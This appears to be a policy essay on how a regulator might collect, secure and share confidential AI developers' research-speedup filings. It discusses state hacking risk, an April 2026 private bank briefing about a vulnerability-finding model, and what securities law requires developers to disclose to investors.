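Suppose a developer spends six months and $300 million of computing power finding a better way to train its models. A rival state that stole the method could use it immediately, even if the file was a year old. If it stole only the figure of 45 percent, it would learn that the developer relied heavily on agents, but not how to build them. The rival might still respond by spending more on its own research or trying harder to break into the developer. The regulator could avoid most of the worst losses by collecting only figures and leaving the methods with the companies.

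A state would also be harder to catch than the EDGAR thieves. The SEC identified the traders by analyzing their trades, but a state that read AI filings to plan its own research would leave no trades.

AI developers are already targets for foreign spies, so opponents of a filing have to show that a government copy would add to the danger. It probably would, because every company's figures would be in one place. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance each year of breaking into any one organization. If its chances at each company were independent, it would have only a 0.03 percent chance of getting all five developers' figures from the companies themselves, but a 20 percent chance of getting them from the regulator. The chances aren't really independent, since companies use much of the same software, but the regulator would still need to be considerably more secure than a typical developer.

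### Who in government should see the filings

Form PF data goes to FSOC because the risks it reveals span the jurisdictions of several regulators. AI has no close counterpart to FSOC. The White House's AI task force brings officials together, but it oversees a voluntary accord and doesn't collect data on automation. ARI suggests its system could be run by a single authority, such as the Commerce Department, or divided among several federal bodies.

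There is a strong case for keeping the data in a single office. Most of what officials want to know about AI research concerns one company at a time, so they have less need than financial regulators to combine data from many agencies. A small team at Commerce could read every filing in full and send other agencies only what they need. Intelligence agencies might need to know that a company's research had sped up sharply, so they could watch for attempts to steal its models. Bank regulators might need a warning about a model's hacking abilities, but they would have no use for a breakdown of its developer's computing power.

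The law should also limit what recipients do with the data. The Defense Department, for example, buys AI services and could use a developer's confidential figures to bargain over price. Federal confidentiality rules may not bind state officials. FSOC's bylaws let it exclude its non-voting members, who include state officials, from discussions of confidential supervisory information. The bylaws also let FSOC sign agreements with those members on how to protect the information. An AI regulator could sign similar agreements with California and New York before sharing data with them.

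#### The April 2026 briefing

An event in April 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has settled these questions in advance. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover unknown software flaws faster than any existing tool or human team. The model had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly, and on April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies supervised access to find and fix flaws in their own software.

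That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley about the model. They had also invited the head of JPMorgan Chase, who couldn't attend but whose bank was already part of Glasswing. The meeting produced no written record, public statement or guidance on what the banks should do, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Yale Journal on Regulation commentary by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School.

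Officials had good reasons to start with the largest banks and to speak to them privately. A successful attack on one of those banks could do the most damage, and in private officials could speak more openly without giving attackers details. But the OCC alone supervises about 1,000 institutions, many of which use the same software. The smaller ones could read Anthropic's announcement but didn't hear what Bessent and Powell thought it meant for banks.

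The lack of a record also creates problems for the banks that did attend. Shah argues that if one of them later suffers an attack, shareholders could claim that its board ignored a warning or that its public filings left out a serious risk. Without a record, neither side could easily prove what officials had said. Shah wants regulators to decide in advance what should trigger such a briefing and who must attend, and to give everyone present a confidential written summary. That seems sensible, though agreeing on the wording first might delay the warning. Officials could avoid this by speaking immediately and sending the summary within a few days.

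A regulator with AI filings would often face such decisions. If one developer's figures jumped, warning banks or power companies might help them prepare, but it would also reveal something about the developer. Banks that trade shares could profit from the news. The regulator would do better to warn everyone in a similar position at once and, where possible, to describe the danger without identifying the developer.

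### What investors could be told

Confidential filing also has to fit with securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors. Listed banks already have this problem. The bank with the neglected office loans can't tell investors that the OCC has issued a matter requiring attention (MRA), but it can disclose the facts behind it, such as how much it has lent against offices and how badly those loans might perform. Securities law may require it to disclose those facts. If the bank claimed to have excellent controls over those loans, it could mislead investors, and the CSI rules would stop it from revealing the finding that contradicted the claim.

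ARI's plan wouldn't put AI developers in quite this position, because it doesn't forbid them to publish their own figures. A developer therefore couldn't tell investors that the regulator had prevented it from disclosing them. Whether it could choose not to disclose a research speedup would depend on what it was selling and what it had already said.

US law doesn't require companies to announce every important fact as soon as they learn it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over a company's silence only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Investors could therefore sue a listed developer that told them its research was progressing at the usual pace while its internal figures showed the pace had doubled. A developer that said nothing about the pace might avoid liability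 for a few weeks, since Form 8-K has no item for research speedups. Staying silent would be harder in its quarterly and annual reports, which must describe trends that management knows about and reasonably expects to affect results materially.

The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Its registration statement must include the material facts that SEC rules require and any others needed to keep it from misleading buyers. Buyers can sue if it omits them. A private company doesn't have to publish a registration statement, but it still can't deceive the investors it raises money from.

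A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion thinks its speedup has a 10 percent chance of adding $200 billion to its value. The expected gain is $20 billion, or 4 percent of the company's value. No fixed percentage makes a fact material, but many investors would want to know about the speedup. They would also want to know whether it was likely to trigger safety requirements that would delay the next product.

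A company selling shares would therefore find it very hard to lawfully conceal a large speedup, though it could usually keep the detailed figures to itself. For example, Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering warns investors that the company may soon reach the speedup threshold in its safety policy. A warning like this gives investors the main point without showing rivals how the company divides its computing power.

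ARI's material-change filing would make it riskier for a developer to say nothing to shareholders. If it reported a material change in its research to the regulator, it would have to explain to shareholders why it hadn't told them too. It could reply that a change can matter for safety without affecting profits, but a court might not believe it. Fear of shareholder lawsuits could also make lawyers reluctant to call any change material, which is another reason to base the filing on numerical triggers.

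Occasionally, telling investors immediately could endanger the public, for example if the news drew attackers to a newly powerful model before the company had secured it. The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks lets a company delay announcing an attack, at first for up to 30 days, if the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Congress could allow the same delay for a research speedup. Until the announcement, insider-trading law would generally bar the company's executives, and any officials who had read the filing, from trading its shares.
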